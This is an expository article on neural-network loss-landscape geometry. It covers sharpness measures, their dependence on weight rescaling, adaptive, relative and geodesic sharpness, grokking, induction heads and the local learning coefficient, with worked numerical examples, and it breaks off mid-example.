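# Loss-landscape geometry as a signal of neural network robustness and stages of training

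## Loss surfaces, perturbations and training: the background

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training searches for weights that give the network few errors, and a single number, the loss, measures how large the errors are. Every setting of the weights has a loss, so the loss forms a surface over all possible settings, called the loss landscape. A trained network sits at or near a low point on this surface. In some networks the loss climbs steeply as soon as the weights move from that point, while in others it hardly changes over a wide region.

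Researchers have claimed that the shape of the loss landscape near a trained network predicts how robust the network is, meaning how well it keeps working when its weights, inputs or data change. They have also claimed that the shape changes during training, and that these changes mark developmental stages, which are periods when a particular structure or behaviour forms inside the network.

The claim about robustness grew out of a 1994 conference paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. They argued that the weights at a flat minimum can be specified less precisely than those at a sharp one, so the network takes fewer bits to describe and should overfit less. In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) described part of their definition as a robustness condition in its own right.

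The claim about stages draws on Sumio Watanabe's work in statistics. *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines* (Watanabe, 1999) studies layered models in which many parameter settings give the same function. It proves that a coefficient no larger than half the number of parameters governs how the models' complexity grows with the amount of data. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracks a local version of that coefficient through training. The local coefficient measures degeneracy, which means that the weights can move in some directions without raising the loss, or while raising it unusually slowly.

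### Loss and gradient descent

Write w for the whole list of weights and f(x; w) for the network's output on an input x. The training loss is an average over the n examples in the training set:

L(w) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; w), yₙ)]

Here y₁ is the right answer for x₁, and ℓ measures the error on one example. The population loss is the same average over everything the source of the data could produce. Nobody can compute it exactly, so practitioners estimate it with a test loss, which is the average over examples they kept out of training. A network overfits when its training loss is low but its population loss is not.

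For a network that outputs probabilities, the usual ℓ is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. It is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. In a language model, the right answer is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss is the average cross-entropy over all positions in many passages of text. Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the probability reaches one, so training can keep lowering the loss and changing the weights even after the network ranks the right answer first on every training example.

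Gradient descent does the moving. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and each training step subtracts a small multiple of it:

new w = old w − η × gradient

The multiplier η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent, the version of the algorithm used in practice, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which adds noise. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some step, and a series of checkpoints records the path training took across the landscape.

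### Curvature

A network with a single weight w might have the loss L(w) = ½aw², where a is positive. The minimum is at w = 0 for any such a. The second derivative, or curvature, is a, and it determines how fast the loss rises on either side. Moving the weight from the minimum by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 if a is 1, but by 0.5 if a is 100. The curvature also affects training, because a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηa. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step brings w ten per cent closer to zero if a is 1, but multiplies it by −9 if a is 100, so training diverges.

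Two weights already allow something that one does not. Suppose a network outputs u + v, the sum of its weights, and the right answer is 1, so that L = (u + v − 1)². Every point on the line u + v = 1 has zero loss, and the landscape is a straight valley with a level floor. There are now four second derivatives to collect (twice in u, twice in v, and the mixed one in either order), and each equals 2. The table that holds them is the Hessian:

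| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | 2 | 2 |
| **v** | 2 | 2 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix are the curvatures along its eigenvectors, and here they are 4 and 0. The eigenvalue 4 is the curvature across the valley, where raising both weights by 0.1 increases the loss from 0 to 0.04. The eigenvalue 0 is the curvature along the floor, where one weight rises as the other falls and the loss stays constant. Raising u alone by 0.1 increases the loss by 0.01, so varying one weight at a time would miss the flat direction that the eigenvalues show.

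With N weights the Hessian has N rows, N columns and N eigenvalues κ₁, …, κ_N. Near a point w* where the gradient is zero, as Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, set out, moving by δ₁, …, δ_N along the natural directions changes the loss by approximately

½ × (κ₁δ₁² + … + κ_Nδ_N²)

A negative eigenvalue means that the loss falls in that direction, and a point with eigenvalues of both signs is a saddle. Sharpness is how much the loss rises when the weights are perturbed slightly. Its simplest measures summarize the eigenvalues, for example by taking the largest one or their sum (the trace). *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a review by Huang and Deng (2026), reports that studies of trained networks repeatedly find a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero. The loss surface of a real network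 is therefore much more like the valley than the parabola.

### Why slices mislead

A surface over a million dimensions can't be drawn, so the familiar pictures of loss landscapes show two-dimensional slices. To make one, researchers pick a point w* and two directions, p and q, and plot L(w* + αp + βq) as α and β vary. The picture depends on p and q, which are often chosen at random. One drawback of random directions, according to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), is that they will very likely be orthogonal to the path that training followed.

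Böttcher and Wheeler found a worse problem with random slices. They showed that the expected curvature of a random slice is proportional to the mean curvature of the full landscape, so a minority of downward-curving directions is outweighed by the rest. They constructed a saddle in which 1,000 directions curve upwards and a smaller number, in the hundreds, curve downwards just as steeply. Of 10,000 random slices through it, only about 0.5% looked like a saddle. When they made the two groups equal in number, about a quarter of random slices still did not look like a saddle.

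The same thing happened with a real network, the image classifier ResNet-56, which has 855,770 weights. At the end of its training, Böttcher and Wheeler measured a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 5007.9 and a smallest of −16.4, which showed that the network had stopped at a saddle. Random slices showed a bowl, and the downward direction became visible only when they sliced along the eigenvectors of those two eigenvalues.

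Random slices also hide flat directions. Suppose a network has a million weights, with ten curvatures of 1,000 and 999,990 of exactly zero. A random direction contains a little of every natural direction, so its expected curvature is the average, 10 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01. The slice therefore looks like a shallow bowl and shows none of the 999,990 independent directions in which the loss is flat. This is why Hoogland and colleagues object that random slices are biased against degeneracy. Slices can also mislead when used to compare networks, because two networks that compute the same function can look different if their weights differ in scale. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) proposed correcting for this by adjusting the random directions to the size of each network's weights.

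### What "robustness" covers

The word stands for tolerance of several quite different disturbances, and the landscape bears on them with varying directness.

Noise in the weights is the simplest case. Analogue hardware adds it, and so does compression, which rounds each weight to fewer digits. This noise moves the weights slightly, so a measure of sharpness captures the damage almost directly, at least if it uses movements of the same size and kind.

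Further training, or fine-tuning, also moves the weights, but in a direction that depends on the new data. In the imaginary landscape with ten steep directions, a random step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.00005 on average, while a step of the same length along a steep direction raises it by 5. A network could therefore withstand random noise and still lose an ability after brief fine-tuning.

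Altering a network's input does not change its weights. The best-known altered inputs are adversarial examples, which contain a small, deliberately chosen change that produces a wrong answer, such as a picture of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon. Relating these changes to a loss surface over the weights requires an extra argument. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) provide one in *The Uncanny Valley* by treating a change of input as if it were a change of weights. If a weight of 2 multiplies an input of 5, then raising the input to 5.5 has the same effect as raising the weight to 2.2, since both give 11. Whether this equivalence is enough to predict adversarial robustness is an empirical question.

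Testing a network on new data does not perturb the network. Performance on new data depends on whether a point that is low on the training surface is also low on the population surface, and it can be much higher there. Böttcher and Wheeler moved the weights of DenseNet-121, an image classifier with about seven million weights, along the direction of negative curvature. They reached a point where the training loss was more than ten times lower than at the start, but the loss on the test images was large.

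### Transformers and induction heads

Much of the work on stages of training concerns the transformer, the network design behind current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Its central operation is attention, which lets information move between positions in the text. At each position the network computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at others, converts the matches into proportions that add up to one, and outputs the sum of the values weighted by those proportions. An attention head is one such unit with its own weights. The original design had eight heads in each attention layer so that different heads could pick up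 different relations.

If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced the mechanism to two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The head in the later layer can then attend to the position whose preceding token matches the current one, and copy the token at that position. The paper's formal test uses repeated sequences of random tokens, on which a table of common word pairs would not help.

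Induction heads matter here because they form suddenly. In models of every size with more than one layer, Olsson and colleagues found a short period early in training when induction heads appear and the model becomes much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an ability called in-context learning. The training loss has a bump during this period. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. When they changed the architecture to shift when induction heads could form, the timing of the improvement shifted too. When they disabled the heads in small models, in-context learning fell greatly. For large models, their evidence is mainly correlational.

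More recent theory suggests that induction heads emerge within only a few dimensions of the landscape. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that when a modified transformer is trained on a minimal task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace. They also observed that three of those dimensions account for the emergence of the head. Low-dimensional pictures of the landscape can therefore be faithful, provided that the dimensions are chosen by analysing the network rather than at random.

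### Grokking

Grokking is a jump in test performance long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered it in small transformers that they trained to fill in tables of arithmetic. In their best-known run, the task was division modulo 97 (arithmetic that wraps round at 97, as hours do at 12), with half the table used for training and half held out for validation. Training accuracy was nearly perfect before 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy showed little sign of improvement until 100,000 steps and approached perfection only near 1,000,000. Networks took longer to generalise when they had less training data. On another task, with 25 to 30% of the table used for training, removing a further one percentage point of the table raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%.

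Why grokking happens remains unsettled. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) propose a loss-landscape explanation in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*. The training and validation examples each define a region of low loss in weight space. If these regions overlap only in part, the weights can enter the training region far from the overlap and drift into the overlap much later, because cross-entropy keeps the weights moving after the network gets every training answer right.

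Their framework led them to a case without grokking. In modular addition, a + b equals b + a, and a random split often puts one of the pair in training and the other in validation. Tian and colleagues kept every such pair on the same side of the split, changed nothing else, and found that validation accuracy stayed low across ten random seeds. Grokking gradually returned as they relaxed the rule towards 70% of pairs. The experiment shows that the choice of training examples matters, not only their number. It is weaker evidence that misalignment is the root cause, because the mirrored split also gives the network less information about the validation examples, and Power and colleagues had already shown that the delay before generalisation can grow very steeply as training data shrinks.

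### The Pythia models

To study stages in larger language models, researchers need checkpoints from throughout training, which most developers do not release. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, published a suite of 16 models for this purpose, with two models at each of eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion weights. One model of each size was trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and the other on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Within each of these two sets, all the models saw the same data in the same order. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads deal with ambiguous words, followed an even smaller Pythia model, with 14 million weights, through all of its checkpoints.

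Each model has 154 checkpoints, saved at the start of training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step until training ends at step 143,000. One change that Biderman and colleagues found with these checkpoints came after step 65,000, when models with 2.8 billion weights or more began to do better on tasks whose terms were frequent in the training data. This correlation was largely absent from the smaller models. Each step processes about two million tokens, so after the first thousand steps, consecutive checkpoints are about two billion tokens apart, and a structure that forms within that interval will seem to appear all at once.

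## Sharpness and why it depends on how weights are scaled

Ranking two networks by sharpness requires a way to measure it, and researchers commonly use four measures. In the formulas below, H is the Hessian at the trained weights w, and δ is a perturbation with Euclidean length ‖δ‖.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | λ_max(H) = the largest of κ₁, …, κ_N |
| Trace | tr(H) = κ₁ + … + κ_N |
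| Worst-case rise | the maximum of L(w + δ) − L(w) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ |
| Average rise | the mean of L(w + δ) − L(w) when each entry of δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ |

At a minimum of the loss, these four measures form two pairs. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that for small ρ, the worst-case rise is about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and the average rise is about ½ρ² times its trace.

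The largest eigenvalue and the trace can rank two networks in opposite orders. Suppose networks A and B each have a million weights. A has the landscape imagined earlier, with ten curvatures of 1,000 and the rest zero, while all million of B's curvatures are 0.1. By the largest eigenvalue, A is 10,000 times sharper than B. By the trace, B is ten times sharper than A (100,000 against 10,000). Both rankings are correct, because a short step in the worst direction raises the loss more in A, while noise spread over all the weights raises it more in B. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026) make a related criticism in *Rényi Sharpness*, arguing that in real spectra the trace mostly reflects the many middling eigenvalues and the largest eigenvalue only the few at the top.

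The symbol ρ also means different things in the two formulas. It is the standard deviation of the noise added to each weight in the average-case formula, and the radius of the ball in the worst-case one. With a million weights and ρ = 0.001, the Gaussian noise has a total length of about 1, a thousand times the ball's radius. The average-case rise in loss can therefore exceed the worst-case rise for the same ρ.

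Away from a minimum, the worst-case rise over a small ball depends more on the slope than on the curvature, and is roughly ρ times the length of the gradient. If that length is 0.1, the largest eigenvalue is 10 and ρ is 0.001, the slope contributes 0.0001 and the curvature only 0.000005. The average rise avoids this problem because uphill and downhill slopes cancel.

### The same function at two sharpnesses

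Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic objection: all these numbers can change while the network's function stays the same. A network with two weights is enough to see it. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right output for an input of 1 is 1, so the loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

Every point with ab = 1 has zero loss, and at every such point the network computes the same function, which returns its input. The Hessian at these points is:

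| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | b² | 1 |
| **b** | 1 | a² |

Its eigenvalues are a² + b² and 0. The zero belongs to the direction along the curve ab = 1. The other eigenvalue depends on where along the curve the network sits:

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Worst-case rise, ρ = 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Average rise, ρ = 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.50 |

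The two networks give the same output for every input, yet one is about fifty times sharper than the other by every measure. The worst-case sharpness is high at (10, 0.1) because a ball of radius 0.1 around that point contains (10, 0), where the network outputs zero for every input.

The oldest definition of flatness fails for a different reason. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region of nearly constant error, and Dinh and colleagues took flatness to be the volume of that region. If "nearly constant" means that ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the region is a strip of width 0.2/a. Its area between a = 1 and a = 10 is 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46, and each further tenfold increase in a adds the same amount, so the total area is infinite. Every minimum on that branch of the curve lies in this same region, so the region's size can't be used to rank them by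 flatness.

Weights can be rescaled in the same way in practical networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. For any positive α, max(0, αz) = α × max(0, z), so multiplying the weights into a ReLU layer by α and dividing the weights out of it by α leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. Dinh and colleagues showed that this rescaling does change the Hessian. It divides second derivatives within the first layer by α², multiplies those within the second layer by α², and leaves the mixed derivatives, which involve one weight from each layer, unchanged. With α = 10, the curvatures of 1 and 1 in the small example become 0.01 and 100.

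Rescaling can therefore turn any minimum with a non-zero Hessian into an equivalent one whose largest eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. Counting the sharp directions has the same problem. Dinh and colleagues showed that in a deeper ReLU network, rescaling can make almost all the non-zero eigenvalues arbitrarily large, with at most as many exceptions as there are weights in the smallest layer. They could not construct a similar failure for a version of the worst-case rise in loss that searches only a random subspace of the weights.

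Each hidden unit can also have its own rescaling factor, instead of sharing one α with the rest of its layer, so a layer with 500 units has 500 independent factors. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) writes out this rescaling for each unit. Some of the flat directions in a loss landscape therefore come from how the weights represent the function, and would be there whatever the network had learned.

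### Whether training reaches such points

One could object that (10, 0.1) is contrived. Dinh and colleagues proved that sharp equivalents exist, but flatness could still correlate with test error among the networks that training actually produces.

The small example only partly supports this reply. When gradient descent takes very small steps on ½(ab − 1)², the quantity a² − b² stays constant. Training that starts at (1, 0) ends where the largest eigenvalue is 2.24, and training that starts at (10, 0) ends where it is 100.02. Both runs end with the same function, so the difference in sharpness comes from the starting weights. With larger steps, sharpness also partly depends on the learning rate. A learning rate of 0.1 makes any minimum with a curvature above 20 unstable, so training cannot settle at (10, 0.1). Andriushchenko and colleagues cite work on gradient descent over the full training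 set in which the largest eigenvalue ends up inversely proportional to the learning rate.

Differences in weight scale are especially likely to distort sharpness comparisons between training algorithms. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), a study of a newer optimizer called Muon, reports that these differences often arise when researchers compare networks trained by different optimizers. The paper also raises the possibility that a new optimizer might favour some other reparametrization that lowers measured sharpness without improving the network.

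Rescaling can raise sharpness without limit, but in the small example it cannot lower it below 2, the value at (1, 1). This lower limit depends on the architecture, and *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) finds that it grows in proportion to depth. With ten weights multiplied together instead of two, the flattest solution has a sharpness of 10, even though the function is the same.

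### Adaptive sharpness

Since rescaling changes the size of the weights, one repair is to change the size of the perturbation with them. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, defined adaptive sharpness as the worst-case rise over perturbations measured relative to each weight:

the maximum of L(w + δ) − L(w) over all δ with ‖(δ₁/|w₁|, …, δ_N/|w_N|)‖ ≤ ρ

The ball becomes an ellipsoid that extends further in the directions of larger weights. An average version adds noise with standard deviation ρ|wᵢ| to each weight wᵢ and measures the average increase in loss. For small ρ, this increase is about ½ρ² times the sum of wᵢ² × (curvature in wᵢ).

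In the example, a² times the curvature in a is 1² × 1 = 1 at (1, 1) and 10² × 0.01 = 1 at (10, 0.1). The same holds for b, with 1² × 1 and 0.1² × 100. The values match because if noise changes a by 5% and b by −3%, their product is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.97 wherever on the curve the network started. Kwon and colleagues proved the general result for any rescaling of individual weights that leaves the loss unchanged.

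The method as implemented differs slightly from its definition. Kwon and colleagues add a small constant η to each |wᵢ| for stability. They also give biases (the constants a network adds to its sums) a fixed perturbation size, because scaling it to the bias would introduce a dependence on shifts. With η = 0.01, the weighted sum of curvatures in the example is 2.04 at (1, 1) and 2.21 at (10, 0.1). *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (2023) accordingly describes the method as only partly scale-invariant.

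Adaptive sharpness also depends on how confident a classifier is. Once a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its last layer makes it more confident without changing any answer. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that this drives adaptive sharpness towards zero. For example, suppose a classifier with one weight w gives the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Its adaptive sharpness, measured as the squared weight times the curvature of the cross-entropy, is 0.17 at w = 5 and 0.0045 at w = 10. A common correction divides the network's raw output scores by their standard deviation before computing the loss.

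Adaptive sharpness scales each weight by its own factor, which does not correct for every symmetry in a transformer. An attention head compares a query q with a key k through their dot product, so rotating both vectors by the same angle leaves the function unchanged. For example, a toy head could have two-number queries and keys and the loss ½(q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ − 1)². At q = k = (1, 0), adaptive sharpness, measured as the sum of each squared weight times its curvature, is 2. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees makes all four numbers 0.71 and halves adaptive sharpness to 1. The plain trace, which sums the curvatures alone, is 2 in both cases, although rescaling the weights can change it.

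da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, identify this as the trouble with adaptive sharpness in transformers. Any invertible matrix can act on the queries if its inverse acts on the keys, and for queries of 64 numbers such a matrix has 4,096 adjustable entries. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) sets out a second freedom of this kind, between the values and the output weights of each head. Andriushchenko and colleagues had counted adaptive sharpness as invariant for vision transformers, but they considered only multiplying the query weights and dividing the key weights by a single number.

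Da Silva and colleagues propose geodesic sharpness as a fix. It treats all weight settings linked by a symmetry as one point and perturbs the network along the shortest paths in the resulting curved space. Keeping only the first-order part of those paths gives adaptive sharpness as a special case. Users must specify the architecture's symmetries in advance, and in practice the method approximates the paths.

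### Relative sharpness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, started from the features that one chosen layer receives. Write φ(x) for the list of features and w for the layer's weight matrix, so that the layer computes wφ(x). Changing the features from φ to φ + Aφ, for some matrix A, has exactly the same effect as changing the weights from w to w + wA. This is the equivalence between altered inputs and altered weights that Walter and colleagues use. Adding up the curvature of the loss over every entry of A gives

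R(w) = the sum over all pairs of rows s, s′ of ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ × tr(H_s,s′)

where ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ is the dot product of two rows of w, and H_s,s′ is the block of second derivatives that pairs the weights of one row with those of the other. For a layer with a single row, R is the squared norm of the weights times the trace of the layer's Hessian. Petzka and colleagues call the quantity relative flatness, but a larger value means a sharper loss, so "relative sharpness" is the clearer name.

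In the two-weight example, R for the layer that holds a is a² × b², which is 1 at both points. In the toy attention head, R for the query weights is also 1 before and after the turn. For linear regression with squared error, the Hessian is the same at every w, so plain sharpness cannot distinguish between solutions. R, however, reduces to a constant times ‖w‖², the penalty used in ridge regression.

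R can change when individual features are rescaled, even if the network's output does not. Suppose a layer computes a weighted sum of two features, each equal to 1, with both weights equal to 0.5, and the loss is half the squared error. Then R = 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the previous layer makes the first feature ten times larger and that feature's weight is divided by ten, the output is unchanged, but R rises to 0.2525 × 101 ≈ 25.5. Adaptive sharpness stays the same under this rescaling. Petzka and colleagues remove R's dependence on feature scale by first dividing each feature by its spread over the sample. An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), gives a measure for single neurons that does not need this step, but it uses the curvature in only one direction per neuron, the one that changes all of that neuron's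 weights by the same percentage.

R also describes only one layer, not the whole network, and it requires a local minimum and a twice-differentiable loss. Even if R and adaptive sharpness are well defined, they may not predict test error.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed dividing each eigenvalue of a layer's Hessian by the sum of the eigenvalues and measuring how uneven the resulting proportions are. Rescaling the layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, so the proportions do not change. For the same reason, the measure cannot distinguish a layer with low curvature from one whose eigenvalues are all a hundred times larger. The invariance also holds only layer by layer.

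Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, measure sharpness by tr(G⁻¹H), where G is the Fisher information, the matrix that gives, to second order, how much the network's predictions change when its weights move. They prove that this measure is unchanged by any smooth reparametrization that preserves the function. The proof requires G to have an inverse, but G has none wherever rescaling is possible, because moving along the curve ab = 1 changes no prediction. Their experiments keep only the diagonal of G and add a small constant to it, and they note that this estimate is only approximately invariant. With a constant of 0.01, and squared error treated as the loss for Gaussian noise of unit variance, the estimate is 1.98 at (1, 1) and 1.50 at (10, 0.1).

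### Flatness without a Hessian

For many networks the difficulty begins before any rescaling, because the quantities in the definitions do not exist. Josz (2025), in *On the geometry of flat minima*, gives the example

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₂ × max(0, x₁) + x₃ − 1)²

At the minimum (0, 1, 1), the curvature in x₁ is 2 on the right and 0 on the left, so the Hessian and its eigenvalues don't exist there. Volumes also fail as a measure, for the reason given above. Even where the Hessian exists, it can miss differences in how fast a function grows around its minima. The function x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴ is zero along the whole line x₂ = 0, and the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian is 2 at every point of that line. But a step of 0.5 in x₂ raises the function by 0.25 from (0, 0) and by 0.81 from (3, 0). Josz reports that gradient descent with slowly shrinking steps converges to (0, 0), so the fourth-order growth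 affects where training ends.

His definition ranks points by flatness instead of assigning each a number. For a point x and a radius r, let M(x, r) be the largest change in the function, up or down, within distance r of x. Then x is at least as flat as y if M(x, r) ≤ M(y, r) for every r below some threshold. A point is flat if it is at least as flat as all nearby points at the same height. The definition needs no derivatives, and it can compare any two points for a very broad class of functions, including all polynomials. Where the function is smooth, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at a flat minimum is no greater than at any nearby minimum of the same height.

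This defines "flat" for a given surface in given coordinates, but it doesn't answer Dinh and colleagues' objection. Josz shows that when two matrices X and Y multiply to a target M, a solution is flat exactly when the spectral norms of X and Y (the most that each can stretch a vector) both equal the square root of the spectral norm of M. In the two-weight example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are therefore flat and (10, 0.1) is not, although all three compute the same function. The ordering is useful for studying where gradient descent goes, but as a signal of what a network has learned, it has the same weakness as the largest eigenvalue.

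### What makes two figures comparable

A sharpness value is hard to interpret without knowing which loss was used. Squared error and cross-entropy give different surfaces, and a penalty on the weights also changes the surface. Adding 0.00005 × ‖w‖² to the loss of a network with a million weights raises every Hessian eigenvalue by 0.0001, which is negligible for the largest eigenvalue but adds 100 to the trace. For classifiers, sharpness also depends on whether the researchers normalized the output scores.

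The loss surface depends on the data as well as the loss function. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare only networks with the same architecture and training set, and measure sharpness on the same training points without augmentation (random alterations of the images). Measured sharpness also depends on how many points are used for each measurement. Many studies find the worst perturbation separately for each small batch and then average the results. This average is at least as large as the sharpness found with one perturbation shared by all the batches, because each batch gets the perturbation that increases its loss the most.

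The shape of the perturbation is what papers most often leave implicit. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, argue that flatness seems to depend on the parametrization only because researchers assume a round ball and then overlook that assumption. Rescaling the weights (a, b) from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) turns a circle of radius 0.1 into an ellipse that extends 1 in a and 0.01 in b, and the loss rises by the same amount within both shapes. Transforming the shape along with the weights keeps the measurement consistent, but it doesn't determine which shape to start from. That choice naturally depends on the disturbance being studied. A round ball suits noise of a fixed size in every weight, while an ellipsoid suits errors proportional to each weight.

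Changing only the size of the step taken from a minimum can reverse a sharpness ranking. Take the one-weight losses w² and ½w² + 100w⁴, the first of which has twice the curvature at zero. A step of 0.01 raises the first by 0.0001 and the second by 0.000051, but a step of 0.1 raises the first by 0.01 and the second by 0.015. Any measure based on the Hessian ranks the second as flatter, as does Josz's ordering. That ranking is wrong for rounding weights to the nearest 0.2, which can move a weight by as much as 0.1.

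## Degeneracy and the local learning coefficient

Sharpness measures how much the loss rises after a step of a given size. Degeneracy describes how much of the weight space around a minimum has almost as low a loss, and how quickly that region shrinks as the allowed increase in loss gets smaller. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) defined it in *The Local Learning Coefficient* by adapting Watanabe's coefficient, which describes a whole model, to a single setting of the weights.

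Take a minimum w* of the population loss, and a small ball around it in which no point has a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss is less than L(w*) + ε. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. If λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly and the minimum is highly degenerate. The constant c depends on the curvature and does not affect the LLC.

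*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) equivalently defines λ as the limit of −log₂(V(ε/2)/V(ε)) as ε → 0. Each time the tolerance ε halves, specifying the region of good weights therefore takes about λ more bits. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also counted bits, but their count depended on the tolerance they chose.

### Worked examples

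For the loss u² + v², the region where the loss is within ε of its minimum is a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. For 100u² + 100v², the area is πε/100, which is a hundred times smaller for every ε, but the exponent λ is still 1.

The loss (u + v)² is zero along the line u + v = 0, and the region where it is below ε is a strip of width √(2ε) around that line. The strip's area is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With a single weight, the loss u⁴ is below ε on an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4, and the loss u⁶ is below ε on an interval of length 2ε^(1/6), so λ = 1/6. Both of these losses have a second derivative of zero at the minimum, so the Hessian does not distinguish them.

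The loss u²v² is zero along both axes. In the square where u and v run from −1 to 1 (using a square instead of a ball changes only the constant), the region is a cross with area

4√ε × (1 + ½ log 1/ε)

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm appears because two lines of minima meet at the origin. At (1, 0) only one of them is nearby, the loss behaves like v², and λ is again 1/2 but m is 1.

The logarithm also makes the exponent hard to estimate at ordinary tolerances. Lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 divides the area of the cross by 5.9, whereas a pure square-root law would divide it by 10. Fitting a power law to those two areas would give an exponent of 0.39 rather than 0.5.

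Volumes are hard to compute directly for more complicated losses, so mathematicians use an integral instead. For u⁴, the integral of (u⁴)^z from 0 to 1 is 1/(4z + 1), which becomes infinite at z = −1/4. For u²v² on the unit square, the integral is 1/(2z + 1)², which becomes infinite at z = −1/2, and the exponent 2 is the multiplicity. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) defines the learning coefficient and the multiplicity through the first pole of such an integral and the order of that pole.

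A 1964 theorem by Heisuke Hironaka makes the method general. Near a minimum, any analytic loss (one that equals its own Taylor series) becomes a product of powers after a suitable change of coordinates. If a coordinate appears in the loss with power 2k and in the volume factor with power h, it gives the ratio (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest ratio is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that tie for it. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that λ is therefore always rational. Algebraic geometers call it the real log canonical threshold. For u² + v², setting u = r and v = rs turns the loss into r²(1 + s²) with volume factor r, which gives λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before.

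### Rescaling and other changes of coordinates

In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², the Hessian trace differed fifty-fold between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The region within ε of the minimum is a strip around the curve ab = 1, with these widths:

| Tolerance ε | Width at (1, 1) | Width at (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.028 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.0028 |

The strip is seven times narrower at the second point, but at both points its width falls tenfold when ε falls a hundredfold. So λ is 1/2 and m is 1 at both.

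Lau and colleagues proved the general result that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates can change c but not λ or m, because it multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants. This covers transformations of an attention head's queries and keys by invertible matrices, which adaptive sharpness does not handle. The result holds only as the tolerance approaches zero, because the volume at any fixed tolerance changes.

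Because of this invariance, the LLC can miss differences in robustness. The same noise raises the loss about fifty times as much at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), yet the LLC is the same at both points. Hoogland and colleagues advise against thinking of the LLC as basin breadth, since it does not measure curvature.

The LLC also depends on how a model represents its functions. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with one weight w between 0 and 1 and the output

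w⁸ × f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) × f₂(x)

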